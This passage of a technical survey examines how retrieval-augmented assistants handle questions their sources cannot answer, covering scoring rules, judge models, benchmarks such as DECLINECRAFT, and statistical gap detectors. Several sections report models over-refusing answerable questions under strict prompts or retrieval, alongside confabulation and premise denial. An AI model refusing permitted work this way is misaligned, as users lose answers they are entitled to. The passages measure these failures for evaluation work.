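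Eighteen questions is a small sample, and asking each one three times doesn't produce 54 independent questions. CustomGPT.ai answered the equivalent of three canaries out of 18 and OpenAI four, which is no real difference. With three out of 18, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 39%. Gemini's result is far enough from both that the difference holds despite the small sample.

### Whether a right answer from memory is a violation

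Of Gemini's 53 canary answers, 33 were right. The scoring used by do Rosario and colleagues penalizes these 33 as heavily as inventions. Kalai and colleagues' scoring would give them full marks, since it doesn't take into account where an answer came from. The choice of scoring method affects the ranking. Each cell below shows the published score on the left and, on the right, the score the product would get if correct canary answers counted as correct.

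| Product | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.757 / 0.777 |
| Gemini | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.588 / 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 / 0.844 | 0.767 / 0.777 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

The paper reports that OpenAI's product leads at every penalty tested, though Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1 without the canary rule. At a penalty of 9, Gemini moves from last place to second.

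The case for penalizing these answers is that an organization that buys a tool for searching its own documents expects an answer from those documents or a statement that they don't contain one. A remembered answer may also be out of date, as with the South Korean fire code. A model's memory is often right on public trivia, but a model that answers every question from memory will presumably do the same for contracts and patient records, where the habit is dangerous because the model has nothing to remember. This last argument is a hypothesis from Do Rosario and colleagues, who tested no private documents.

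On the other hand, the user got a true answer. A rule that scores a true answer no better than an invention can rank a less useful assistant higher, and −4 is an odd penalty for an answer that did no harm. The rule also mixes two measurements, because a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether a product gave false answers or true ones from the wrong source.

The results make the dispute a little less important. Gemini was right on 62% of the canaries it answered, well below the 80% needed to break even with a penalty of 4. Even with full marks for its 33 right answers, it would lose 80 points for the 20 wrong ones, so it would have scored higher by declining them all. For an office with private records, it makes most sense to count remembered answers separately and to penalize them in the final score unless the reply labels them as general knowledge.

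The canaries' effect on the total score depends on how common they are. They made up only 1.8% of this test, which is why a product could answer nearly all of them and still score 0.793. If a fifth of the questions lacked a source and the products behaved the same way, then with a penalty of 4, OpenAI's product would score about 0.54, CustomGPT.ai's about 0.50 and Gemini about −0.08, which is slightly worse than a system that never answers. These estimates assume that no answer to a question without a source could be right. An office should therefore weight its test results by the share of missing-source questions in its own log.

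### Questions the sources cover only in part

Real questions often have several parts. A tenant might ask how to report damp, how long the landlord has to respond and whether this year's orders excuse a late notice, but the corpus might cover only the first. Marking the whole reply right or wrong would hide how the assistant handled each part.

Mohammadi's *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small pilot that scored each part of a three-part question separately. The test has five scenarios about immigration, studying abroad and software tools, with one such question each. The model gets reference material covering one, two or all three parts, in six combinations, which makes 30 cases. Many cases invite an inference that the material doesn't support. In one, the model reads that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the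 applicant, but isn't told what the surcharge covers. It could easily conclude that paying makes healthcare free for the whole family.

A judge model gives each part a verdict. For parts the material doesn't cover, it records whether the reply makes a claim anyway. Silence and "I don't know" are both fine, but a hedge doesn't cancel a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as one. For parts the material covers, the judge records whether the reply answers from the material, answers but adds something unsupported, or needlessly withholds an answer. An added claim counts even if it's true, and Do Rosario and colleagues take the same position on canaries.

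Mohammadi ran two small models five times on each case, first with the material alone and then with a sentence added to the prompt. That sentence told the model to answer only from the material and to say which parts of the question the material didn't cover.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% → 0% | 90% → 6% |
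| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% → 2% | 26% → 8% |
| Covered parts needlessly withheld | 0% → 0% | 1% → 7% |

Most of the gap-filling was therefore a default that one sentence could switch off, though this also led the weaker model to make some false refusals. The remaining errors were mostly in answers to questions the material covered, where the replies overstated what it said. For example, the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but a reply said that the score needed is 6.5. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". In the legal-aid office, the same kind of error would turn "courts usually excuse a late notice if the landlord knew" into "the court will excuse it". A caseworker would probably find these errors harder to notice than an invented order, because the source exists and says nearly the same thing.

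The pilot used 30 cases by one writer, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in general. Claude Haiku's near-perfect results with the extra sentence also suggest that the cases are too easy to show differences between strong models.

### How far to trust the judge

The 2% and 8% figures for added claims came from replies scored by Claude Haiku 4.5. When Mohammadi had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, score the same replies, the figures rose to 17% and 19%.

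Switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet also removed a difference between the models. Without the extra sentence, and with Haiku as judge, Claude Haiku was scored as handling 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 44%, a gap of 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19). With Sonnet as judge, the figures were 30% and 32%, and the interval for the gap was −11 to 8 points. Haiku may have favored its own replies as judge, since the switch to Sonnet increased the number of added claims found in Haiku's replies more than in Llama's. But most of the change looks like general leniency, and the data can't settle whether there was favoritism because both judges come from one company.

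Mohammadi also labeled replies by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. They matched the hand labels on 28 of 30 parts under early rules that had no verdict for added claims. Agreement fell to 18 of 30 after Mohammadi introduced that verdict, though five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's own mistakes. With clearer rules and new replies, agreement was 20 of 30 for Haiku and 22 of 30 for Sonnet. Both people and models can easily tell whether a reply answers a question, but they struggle to tell whether it slightly overstates the source.

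This is why judges look much better in tests with short factual answers. The three judges in the canary study agreed unanimously on 98.9% of gradings, and Moon's main grader matched human-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 random replies. Neither figure applies to long replies about a handbook.

An off-the-shelf metric may not help. RAGAS faithfulness, a common score for retrieval systems, measures the share of a reply's statements that the supplied passages support. Mohammadi tried it on 20 hand-labeled replies, and it marked down every one, including five with no unsupported claim. The metric treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so it penalizes the correct reply when the source is missing.

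The judge's verdict can also depend on what other material it is given. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, tested a system of five language-model agents that answers questions using 245 Korean policy reports. They had a judge grade the same 100 answers twice, once with the record of the system's own checking step and once without it. The mark for correctness was the same both times for 95 answers and higher with the record for the other five. An office comparing two systems should give the judge only the question, the correct answer, the source passages and the reply. A caseworker should read every reply that the judge calls a confabulation. They should also read a sample of those it passes, because the judge is more likely to overlook an invented claim than to flag a supported one.

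### Replies that decline and then answer anyway

Khoeurn and colleagues used 100 questions, ten of which had no answer in the reports. One of the ten was about the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for its on-demand bus service. MARO replied that the material didn't state the figure, then described the subsidies the city had given to ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020. Acknowledging that the answer is missing but giving related information in its place is a hedge.

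The researchers sorted replies into clean refusals, hedges and answers. Over three runs on the unanswerable questions, MARO gave 24 hedges, 6 answers and no clean refusals. Its abstention rate is therefore 80% if a hedge counts as abstaining and 0% if it doesn't. A simple retrieval system cleanly refused all 30 times, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run. In about half of those false refusals, the search had returned at least one of the passages with the needed evidence.

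Yes-or-no coding also failed in practice. The judge model agreed with human reviewers on whether a reply had properly declined in only 45 of 80 cases. A crude rule agreed in 67. It counted a reply as a clean refusal if it contained the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and was shorter than 400 characters. Nobody checked by hand how the rule separated hedges from answers. Moon found a similar gap between scoring methods with one small reasoning model. A language-model grader that judged the substance of each reply counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

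Khoeurn and colleagues argue that a hedge with another year's figure can mislead a reader as much as a confident wrong answer. That is true of the bus budget, but some hedges are what a caseworker needs. One reply might say, "I can't see this year's orders. In the published appeals, judges excused late notices when the landlord already knew." This declines the question and gives supported, clearly labeled information. Another might say, "I can't see this year's orders, but the court has probably kept excusing notices up to 14 days late." This invents a rule, yet the three-way coding classes both replies as hedges. The office should mark each hedge by the claims that follow the admission. If the passages support those claims and the reply doesn't present them as the missing answer, the hedge should get the same mark as an abstention. Otherwise, it should get the full penalty.

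## What instructions, larger models and more retrieval change

Now that the legal-aid office has a test and a way to score it, it will probably try the easiest changes first: a stricter prompt, a larger or newer model, more thinking time, or more retrieved passages. Several of these make an assistant better at answering questions the corpus covers but worse at declining those it doesn't. The fullest comparison is DECLINECRAFT, the Minecraft test that Thakur and colleagues published in October 2026.

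### A game wiki with a cut-off date

The Minecraft wiki keeps old versions of its pages, so the researchers could rebuild it as it stood on March 31, 2025. The models search only that version. The 300 unanswerable questions come from 170 pages that editors created later, and the 700 answerable ones come from the old pages. Each question opens with a short scenario about a player and then asks about a fact from a related page. A model writes the scenario from old passages, and a second model checks whether the old wiki contains the answer. The researchers also read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones.

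In one question, a player asks how many armor points copper horse armor would give. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 29, 2025. The search returned pages that give values for leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the context listed only those four materials and didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking switched on, gave a premise denial. It replied that copper horse armor is not a recognized item and would give 0 points, then offered the value for golden armor. Without any search results, Llama 3.3 70B confabulated an answer of 8 points.

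Only replies like Gemma's count toward the correct abstention rate, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model replies that it doesn't have the answer, without guessing or denying the premise.

Some developers don't publish a training cut-off, so their models might have seen the newer pages. To check, the researchers asked every model the 300 questions without giving it any documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ends in June 2024, so its correct answers must have been guesses based on older game rules. No model with an unknown cut-off did better, so there is no sign that any of them had learned the newer pages.

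### One search helps, but further searches undo part of the gain

The study tested 27 models, 13 of them with thinking both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration answered all 1,000 questions without retrieval, with five passages from a single search, and with iterative retrieval. In iterative retrieval, the model judges whether its passages are sufficient and can request up to two more rounds. The table shows averages over the 40 configurations.

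| Measure | No retrieval | One search | Up to two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable questions: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable questions: answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it in none, even though the passages never contained the answer. Perhaps a list of four other materials makes it easier for a model to notice that copper is missing, but nobody has tested this. The prompts also differed slightly. The model could reply that "the provided context" lacked the answer when it had passages, but otherwise had to reply that it didn't know.

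Iterative retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and raised it in none. For example, one question is about the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search, but after more searches it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and answered as if the two were the same.

Whether the extra rounds are worthwhile depends on how often sources are missing. If one question in ten lacks a source, these averages imply that iterative retrieval would add about seven correct answers and about ten unsupported replies per 1,000 questions. The gain in correct answers is small partly because the first search rarely missed the target passage. An office with a weaker search would gain more from searching again.

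### Stricter instructions

All these results come from prompts that already included an instruction to decline. The DECLINECRAFT prompt told models to refuse if neither the context nor their own knowledge contained the answer, and it gave them a sentence to use. Even so, they abstained on only 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval.

Thakur and colleagues tested a stricter prompt, taken from another benchmark, that tells the model to answer from the context alone. They tried it on nine configurations, with a single passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones under the researchers' own prompt. Much of this over-refusal came from following the prompt, since the passage was the one the question came from in only 46% of cases. In the partial-coverage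 pilot, where the prompt always included the material for the answerable parts, adding one sentence removed most unsupported claims with little downside. A context-only rule therefore works best when the search finds the right material.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested missing evidence and misleading evidence separately. It gave three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from two public datasets. In the missing condition, the model got five passages that ranked highly in the search but didn't contain the answer. In the misleading condition, one passage was the correct one with its answer changed. For example, when the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The answer could be swapped cleanly for 532 questions, and the missing and misleading columns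 below use only those.

| Instruction or check | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the context | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also abstain if the context is insufficient | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if a confident answer from memory differs | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
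| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident answer from memory | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Adding one sentence of instruction nearly eliminated answers when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was complete, it also made the models withhold about an eighth of the answers they had given without it, though slightly over half of the withheld answers had been wrong. Step-by-step reasoning added little.

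None of the three prompts helped much with misleading passages. With the abstention instruction, 63% of the answers given misleading passages repeated the planted error. Setiawan concludes that such prompts make a model check whether the context is sufficient, but not whether it is correct. The two checks against the model's memory caught more errors, but they discarded many correct answers and can't help with facts the model never learned. If the legal-aid office's corpus contains a superseded handbook page with last year's deadline, no prompt is likely to reveal that the current page is missing, so the office has to remove the old one.

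Setiawan's near-perfect results on missing evidence may depend on the reply format. The models had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", so they had to decide each time. The small models that Chen and colleagues tested did far worse with a similar instruction. This explanation is untested, but it fits a result from the medical benchmark MedAbstain. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) report in *MuninAI* that an explicit option to abstain had a far larger effect on that benchmark than a cleverer prompt or a larger model.

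### When retrieval makes a model withhold what it knew

Retrieved passages can also lead a model to decline questions it would have answered correctly without them. Fischer and colleagues built Munin, an assistant that a research group runs on its own computers to search its papers. They tested it on 199 biology questions whose source papers were all in the collection. From memory alone, Qwen3.8-27B answered 38.7% correctly and abstained on 4.0%. With the top five search results in the prompt, it answered only 21.1% correctly and abstained on 49.8%. The older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 33.7% correct to 12.6% and abstained on 74.9%. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, also dropped, but mainly because 162 of its 199 replies ended without a final message, so its result is little evidence about refusal.

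Accuracy makes this look worse than it is. Without documents, Qwen3.8 gave wrong answers to 57.3% of the questions, and with them to 29.1%. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the scores per 100 questions are

$$\text{memory alone: } 38.7 - 57.3k \qquad \text{with five documents: } 21.1 - 29.1k$$

The two setups score the same at $k \approx 0.62$. At any higher penalty the more cautious one does better, but at a penalty of 1 both score below zero, so refusing every question would be better than either.

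The better remedy is to improve the search. Munin's full system, which can search repeatedly, read whole papers and alert the model when a search finds nothing, answered 87.4% of questions correctly with Qwen3.8 and abstained on 7.5%. When the researchers removed the source papers and cut off internet access, the system abstained on about nine in ten questions it had answered correctly before. Repeated searching therefore doesn't have to damage abstention as it did in DECLINECRAFT, but the two systems differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

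Some over-refusals happen even when the search succeeds. In DECLINECRAFT, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off declined to name the animal that frightens cave spiders, even though the top passage gave the answer (armadillos).

Tests built on invented facts can't show whether retrieved passages stop a model from giving answers it remembers. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) has 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, plus 54 unanswerable versions made by removing every supporting passage. No model can know these answers from memory, so it has none to withhold. The office should add some questions about general housing law that the model answers correctly from memory, and ask them again with five passages in the prompt.

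### Larger and newer models

In DECLINECRAFT, neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention after one search. The rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) was −0.24 with total size across the 20 open-weight models and −0.16 with release month across all 27 models. Accuracy on answerable questions did rise with size (correlation 0.60).

These samples are too small to establish that size and date make no difference. A correlation of −0.16 across 27 models is compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a slight improvement. The samples also include no models from after April 2026 and no large flagship from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Still, the results show that switching to a larger or newer model can't be relied on to solve the problem.

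Newer models seem to decline about as often as older ones, but they more often do it by wrongly claiming that the thing asked about doesn't exist. After one search, Command A, released in March 2025, abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, while the Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 averaged 35.1%. If these premise denials counted as abstentions, the figures would be 72.0% and 73.9%. Under that looser rule, abstention rises with release date (correlation 0.47). A benchmark that counts denials as abstentions could therefore show steady progress while users get more of these false replies.

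The choice of model still makes a large difference. After one search, the rate of correct abstention ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off, which attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B had the best balance, with a correct abstention rate of 83.3% and attempts at 95.7% of the answerable questions. Its result may be slightly inflated, because the researchers had also used it to check that the unanswerable questions were unanswerable.

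### More thinking

The concern that reasoning harms abstention became prominent in 2025. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, including questions with false premises, missing details, no known answer, or answers that had changed since training. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Giving s1.1 a longer reasoning budget improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

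Those models are now several generations old, and there seem to be no published scores on the full benchmark for the leading models of late 2026. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial update, using problems with a premise removed and four subsets of AbstentionBench, including one on medical diagnosis. In an initial comparison of closed and open models, the models abstained on between 18.6% and 41.4% of underspecified questions.

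The researchers then used a judge model to assess the reasoning as well as the final replies. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified missing information in 52.9% of the incomplete questions but abstained in only 21.1%. After identifying the gap, it usually made an assumption and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues had also seen reasoning that expressed doubt followed by a definite answer.

A prompt closed most of this gap. When Gu and colleagues told Qwen3 to check first whether it had all the necessary information, it detected the missing information in 72.8% of cases and abstained in 65.8%. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 97.5% to 94.0%. The instruction is worth trying, but it may help less with missing sources. A careful reader can see from a mathematics problem that a number is missing, but nothing in the caseworker's question shows that the orders are outside the corpus.

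DECLINECRAFT reports a different failure, in which thinking leads models to deny a question's premise instead of abstaining. Without retrieval, switching thinking on turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 denials into abstentions, across about 3,400 matched pairs of replies. Correct abstention fell by 14 points on average. There would be no overall drop if denials counted as abstentions, so thinking changed how models declined more than how often they did. After one search, thinking raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount for the other seven, so an office has to test its own model with thinking on and off.

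### Why more text or more thought can hurt

Longer prompts contain more passages that a model can mistake for an answer. Thakur and colleagues tested 11 models with five and with ten passages from a single search. Correct abstention fell from 56.8% to 51.7% with the additional passages, and it was 44.9% with iterative retrieval. The amount of text therefore explains some of the drop under iterative retrieval, and possibly more than this comparison suggests, because iterative retrieval can supply up to 15 passages. Iterative retrieval also changes the search queries and asks the model to assess its own context, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

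A better search might likewise find more convincing near-matches. The researchers compared six search methods on 12 models. Plain keyword search gave the highest average abstention, 59.4%, but it lowered each model's accuracy on answerable questions by about three to six points compared with the standard mix of keyword and vector search. Adding query rewriting and a second model to rerank the results lowered abstention from 54.7% to 49.8%, and it fell for every model. Only 3 of the 60 comparisons between an alternative method and the standard one were significant, so this explanation has weaker support.

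The background in a question also affects how often models abstain correctly. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage used to write the player's scenario, which was related to the story but didn't contain the missing fact. When the researchers removed the scenarios, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, and all ten models improved. They removed the scenario from both the search query and the prompt, so it isn't clear which change helped. A caseworker's question often includes a tenant's whole history, and the office could try searching on the question alone.

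Premise denials may be common because models treat their knowledge as current. The DECLINECRAFT prompts never mentioned that the game might contain newer items, and the researchers haven't tested whether saying so would help. The office could easily test this by stating the corpus's end date in the prompt and telling the model that there may be orders or rules it cannot access.

Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning training harms abstention because developers reward correct final answers, which encourages guessing just as accuracy scores do. They found some support in Tülu 3, a model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. But the researchers didn't train a version that was also rewarded for abstaining, so the comparison can't show that the missing reward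 caused the drop.

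## Detecting a gap from the retrieved passages

Prompts, larger models and longer reasoning all leave the decision to decline with the model that writes the answer. An office can instead add a separate check before that model runs, using the question and the search results to score whether the passages are sufficient. The check works with any model, and the office doesn't have to generate an answer when the passages are judged insufficient. But it can't distinguish a corpus gap from a retrieval miss, because the passages lack the answer in both cases. A low score is therefore a reason to search again, and to decline only if the score stays low.

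The checks that need the least compute use only the similarity scores the search has already produced. Others use more compute to read the passages, and the most structured of these list the facts a question needs and look for each one.

### Comparing a question with answerable ones

A similarity score means little alone, but it is more informative beside the scores of questions that the corpus can answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, built a goodness-of-fit test on this idea. Such a test checks whether an observation fits an expected distribution:

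1. The builder collects reference questions that the corpus can answer.
2. The system runs a search for each one and computes a statistic from the similarity scores. A higher value means a worse match.
3. The system computes the same statistic for a new question.
4. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of answerable questions that match the corpus even worse than the new one does.

With $n$ reference questions, $m$ of which have a statistic no higher than the new question's, the formula is

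$$p = 1 - \frac{1+m}{1+n}.$$

Suppose the legal-aid office has 199 reference questions and a caseworker asks about mooring fees for houseboats. Only 3 reference questions have a more extreme statistic, so $m = 196$ and $p = 1 - 197/200 = 0.015$. With a cut-off of 0.05, the system flags the question. (Statisticians more often add one to the count of extreme cases, which gives 4/200 = 0.020 and never produces a p-value of exactly zero.)

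A p-value of 0.015 means that few answerable questions match the corpus this badly. It does not mean that the source has a 98.5% chance of being missing. The cut-off of 0.05 wrongly flags about 5% of answerable questions, provided the reference questions resemble what users ask.

Li and colleagues compared seven statistics on two medical corpora: 18 textbooks and a collection of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. Each test mixed 300 questions written from the corpus with 300 from another dataset. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

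| Statistic, from up to 32 nearest passages | Textbooks, other medical exam questions | PubMed, other biomedical research questions | PubMed, common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the best passage | 0.854 | 0.657 | 0.999 |
| Similarity of the 32nd passage | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.999 |
| Average similarity | 0.859 | 0.581 | 0.999 |
| Entropy (how evenly the scores are spread) | 0.788 | 0.582 | 0.751 |
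| Energy (a sum that gives high scores more weight) | 0.860 | 0.582 | 0.999 |
| Fisher's combination of 32 separate tests | 0.859 | 0.579 | 0.997 |
| Simes's combination of 32 separate tests | 0.857 | 0.588 | 0.993 |

Most of the statistics separate common-sense questions from biomedical ones almost perfectly. When both sets of questions are biomedical, the results depend on the corpus. On the textbooks, six of the seven statistics scored about 0.86 against the exam questions in the table, and 0.94 to 0.97 against three other biomedical datasets. On PubMed, all seven scored much closer to chance against other research questions. The labels may partly explain the PubMed results, because the researchers counted any question from another dataset as outside the corpus without checking whether the corpus could answer it. PubMed abstracts may well answer some of the other research questions.

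Still, a test based on similarity should be weak when the corpus covers the topic but lacks the fact. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) reports the same difficulty with searches over tables, which usually found the right group of related tables but often did little better than chance at picking the one that held the answer. The caseworker's question about late repair notices will closely match the handbook's pages on repair notices, so its p-value will look normal. The test is useful for catching questions on topics the handbook doesn't cover, such as houseboats, and it takes almost no computation to run.

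The embedding model also matters, and the best one for search may be poor at detecting gaps. MedCPT, trained on biomedical data, gave the best accuracy on the exam questions but the lowest AUROC for detecting questions outside the corpus.

An office without reference questions can have a language model write them from its passages. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5. On PubMed, the generated questions gave nearly the same cut-offs as real ones, but on the textbooks they made the test slightly less likely to flag a question. The 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds with generated questions, so the office should check the false-alarm rate on a sample from its log.

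### Testing whether users' questions have drifted

The same statistic can reveal that users have started asking about things the corpus covers badly. The office computes it for a batch of older, answerable questions and for a batch of recent ones, then plots for each batch the share of questions at or below every value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the largest vertical gap between the two curves and reports a shift if

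$$\text{gap} > \sqrt{-\ln\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)\cdot\frac{n+m}{2nm}},$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the batch sizes and $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With 50 questions in each batch and $\alpha = 0.05$, the gap has to exceed about 0.27. With 200 in each, 0.14 is enough.

Li and colleagues ran this test 500 times for each mixture of questions, with batches of 50. When 30% of the recent batch were common-sense questions, the test detected the shift every time. Other medical exam questions had to make up at least 60% of the batch to be detected every time. An office could run the test monthly to notice a wave of questions on a new topic. However, the test detects only change, so if a fifth of caseworkers' questions have always been about unreported orders, the curves will match and it will miss the gap. A change in how people phrase their questions could also trigger a detection.

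### Predicting failure from the pattern of scores

Two searches can have the same top score but very different scores below it. Suppose the best passage scores 0.80 in both searches, but the 25th scores 0.78 in one and 0.60 in the other. In the first search no passage stands out, which suggests that the search found many related passages but no clear match.

Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested whether such patterns predict success better than the top score does. They used 11 search methods on 28 datasets and counted a search as successful if it returned at least one relevant passage. Two of their simplest measures are

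$$\text{gap} = s_1 - s_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_1 \times \sigma,$$

where $s_1$ is the top score, $s_k$ is the score of the last passage returned and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions need logical reasoning to match with a document, the top score had an AUROC between 0.520 and 0.611, barely better than guessing. The gap between the first and 25th scores reached 0.605 to 0.653. The improvement was larger on some ordinary searches. With one embedding model, the AUROC rose from 0.583 to 0.741 when the researchers used the second measure. Keyword search benefited much less, and on ordinary questions the top score did slightly better than the gap.

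Answer accuracy improves, but only slightly. Given the top five passages for each BRIGHT question, Qwen3.6-27B answered 63.5% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 68.8% when it answered only the half with the largest gaps, and to 74.1% when it answered only the top tenth. A system that declined nine out of ten questions would still get about a quarter of the rest wrong.

*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) combines up to nine features in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The features include the top score, the difference between the top two scores, the average of the top three and the number of words in the question. The calculation takes under a millisecond, but the regression has to be fitted on questions whose correct passages are known. Bacellar used roughly 500 to 1,000 per dataset.

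On MuSiQue, the test with linked passages, a search pipeline that used a language model to pick passages missed at least one needed passage for 39.5% of the questions. The failure rate fell to 20.6% among the half of the questions that the formula rated safest. With plain vector search, the overall failure rate was 62.1%. The published figures suggest that the main problem is the search, although Bacellar argues that these failures are harder to predict. Averaged over all answer rates, the formula raised the share of successful searches by 21 percentage points with the language-model pipeline and 19 with plain vector search, compared with a random order.

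The most useful feature on MuSiQue was question length, because longer questions tended to need more steps. On another dataset, length alone did as well as the whole formula. These results may not hold in the office, where a question may be long only because a caseworker pasted in a tenant's history.

Both studies used questions whose relevant passages were in the collection, so every failure they predicted was a retrieval miss. A corpus gap may produce different scores. If the handbook holds last year's deadline but not this year's, the old page could score well above the others, which these measures would treat as a sign of success. Five pages that all state the right deadline would have similar scores, which the measures would treat as a sign of failure. An office should test these measures on the missing-source pairs it built before relying on them.

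Some systems store facts as a graph, which offers another signal that takes little compute. In *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?*, Goswami (2026) adds up the strength of the connections between the facts a system used for an answer and the nearby facts it left out. For example, a system might conclude that Alice was born in France because she was born in Paris and Paris is in France. If the graph also links those facts to one about Alice that the system didn't use, the sum is above zero and the answer is less certain.

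On a test with 400 multi-step questions, this sum gave an area under the precision curve of 0.785, against 0.736 for the best score-based measure. The system correctly answered all 71 questions for which the sum was zero, although with so few questions the true error rate could still be about 4%. The method needs no labeled answers, but its reliability depends on what the connections mean. It was much less reliable on other benchmarks, and Goswami suspects that connections based on general similarity or closeness in time are poor indicators of a gap. A sparse corpus might also give a falsely reassuring zero because it holds few other facts to connect.

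### Asking a model whether the passages suffice

Scores measure how close the passages are to the question, so the next step is to have a model read the passages. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the usual definition for this approach, which is that a set of passages is sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

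The definition deliberately doesn't require the answer to be true, because a running system has no correct answer to compare with. A superseded handbook page with last year's deadline therefore counts as sufficient, so even a perfect judge would let the assistant repeat the old deadline.

To test automatic judges, people labeled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched their labels on 93.0% of the pairs, and FLAMe, a smaller model, matched 87.8%. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the passages matched 80.9%, but this method works only in a test, where the answer is already known. With 115 pairs, Gemini's true accuracy could be between about 87% and 96%.

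Joren and colleagues then used the judge to study how models behave when the passages fall short. The models of the time often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. In a particularly steep rise that Chen and colleagues, whose detector comes next, quote from the study, the rate of wrong answers went from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Harder questions may explain some of that rise, because a search is more likely to fail on them. The models also differed a lot. Gemma 27B invented answers most often on two of three datasets, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o when the passages were insufficient.

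In Joren and colleagues' study, retrieval lowered abstention overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them, and Claude's fell from 84.1% to 52%. In DECLINECRAFT, by contrast, a single search made models abstain more. The results differ partly because the studies counted different questions. Joren and colleagues included questions whose passages contained the answer, so some of the drop was desirable, whereas the DECLINECRAFT rates cover only unanswerable questions.

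Declining whenever a judge finds the passages insufficient discards many good answers to public questions, because the large models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with passages judged insufficient correctly. They remembered some answers, guessed others from a short list of options, and sometimes combined partial information in the passages with what they already knew. In other cases, the judge had mistakenly called the passages insufficient.

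Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judge's label with the model's own confidence, using a small formula fitted on answers already marked right or wrong. At a given answer rate, the combination raised accuracy among the answers given by up to 2 to 10 points compared with confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the label's fitted weight was zero. An office with private records has less reason to combine the two, because a model can't remember this year's unreported orders. Declining on the label alone would discard few correct answers to questions about them.

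Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* recommends checking whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the model answers, and retrieving more passages or reordering them if they are not. The main obstacle is the compute required, because a large judge model has to read every set of passages.

### RINSE, a small judge with three signals

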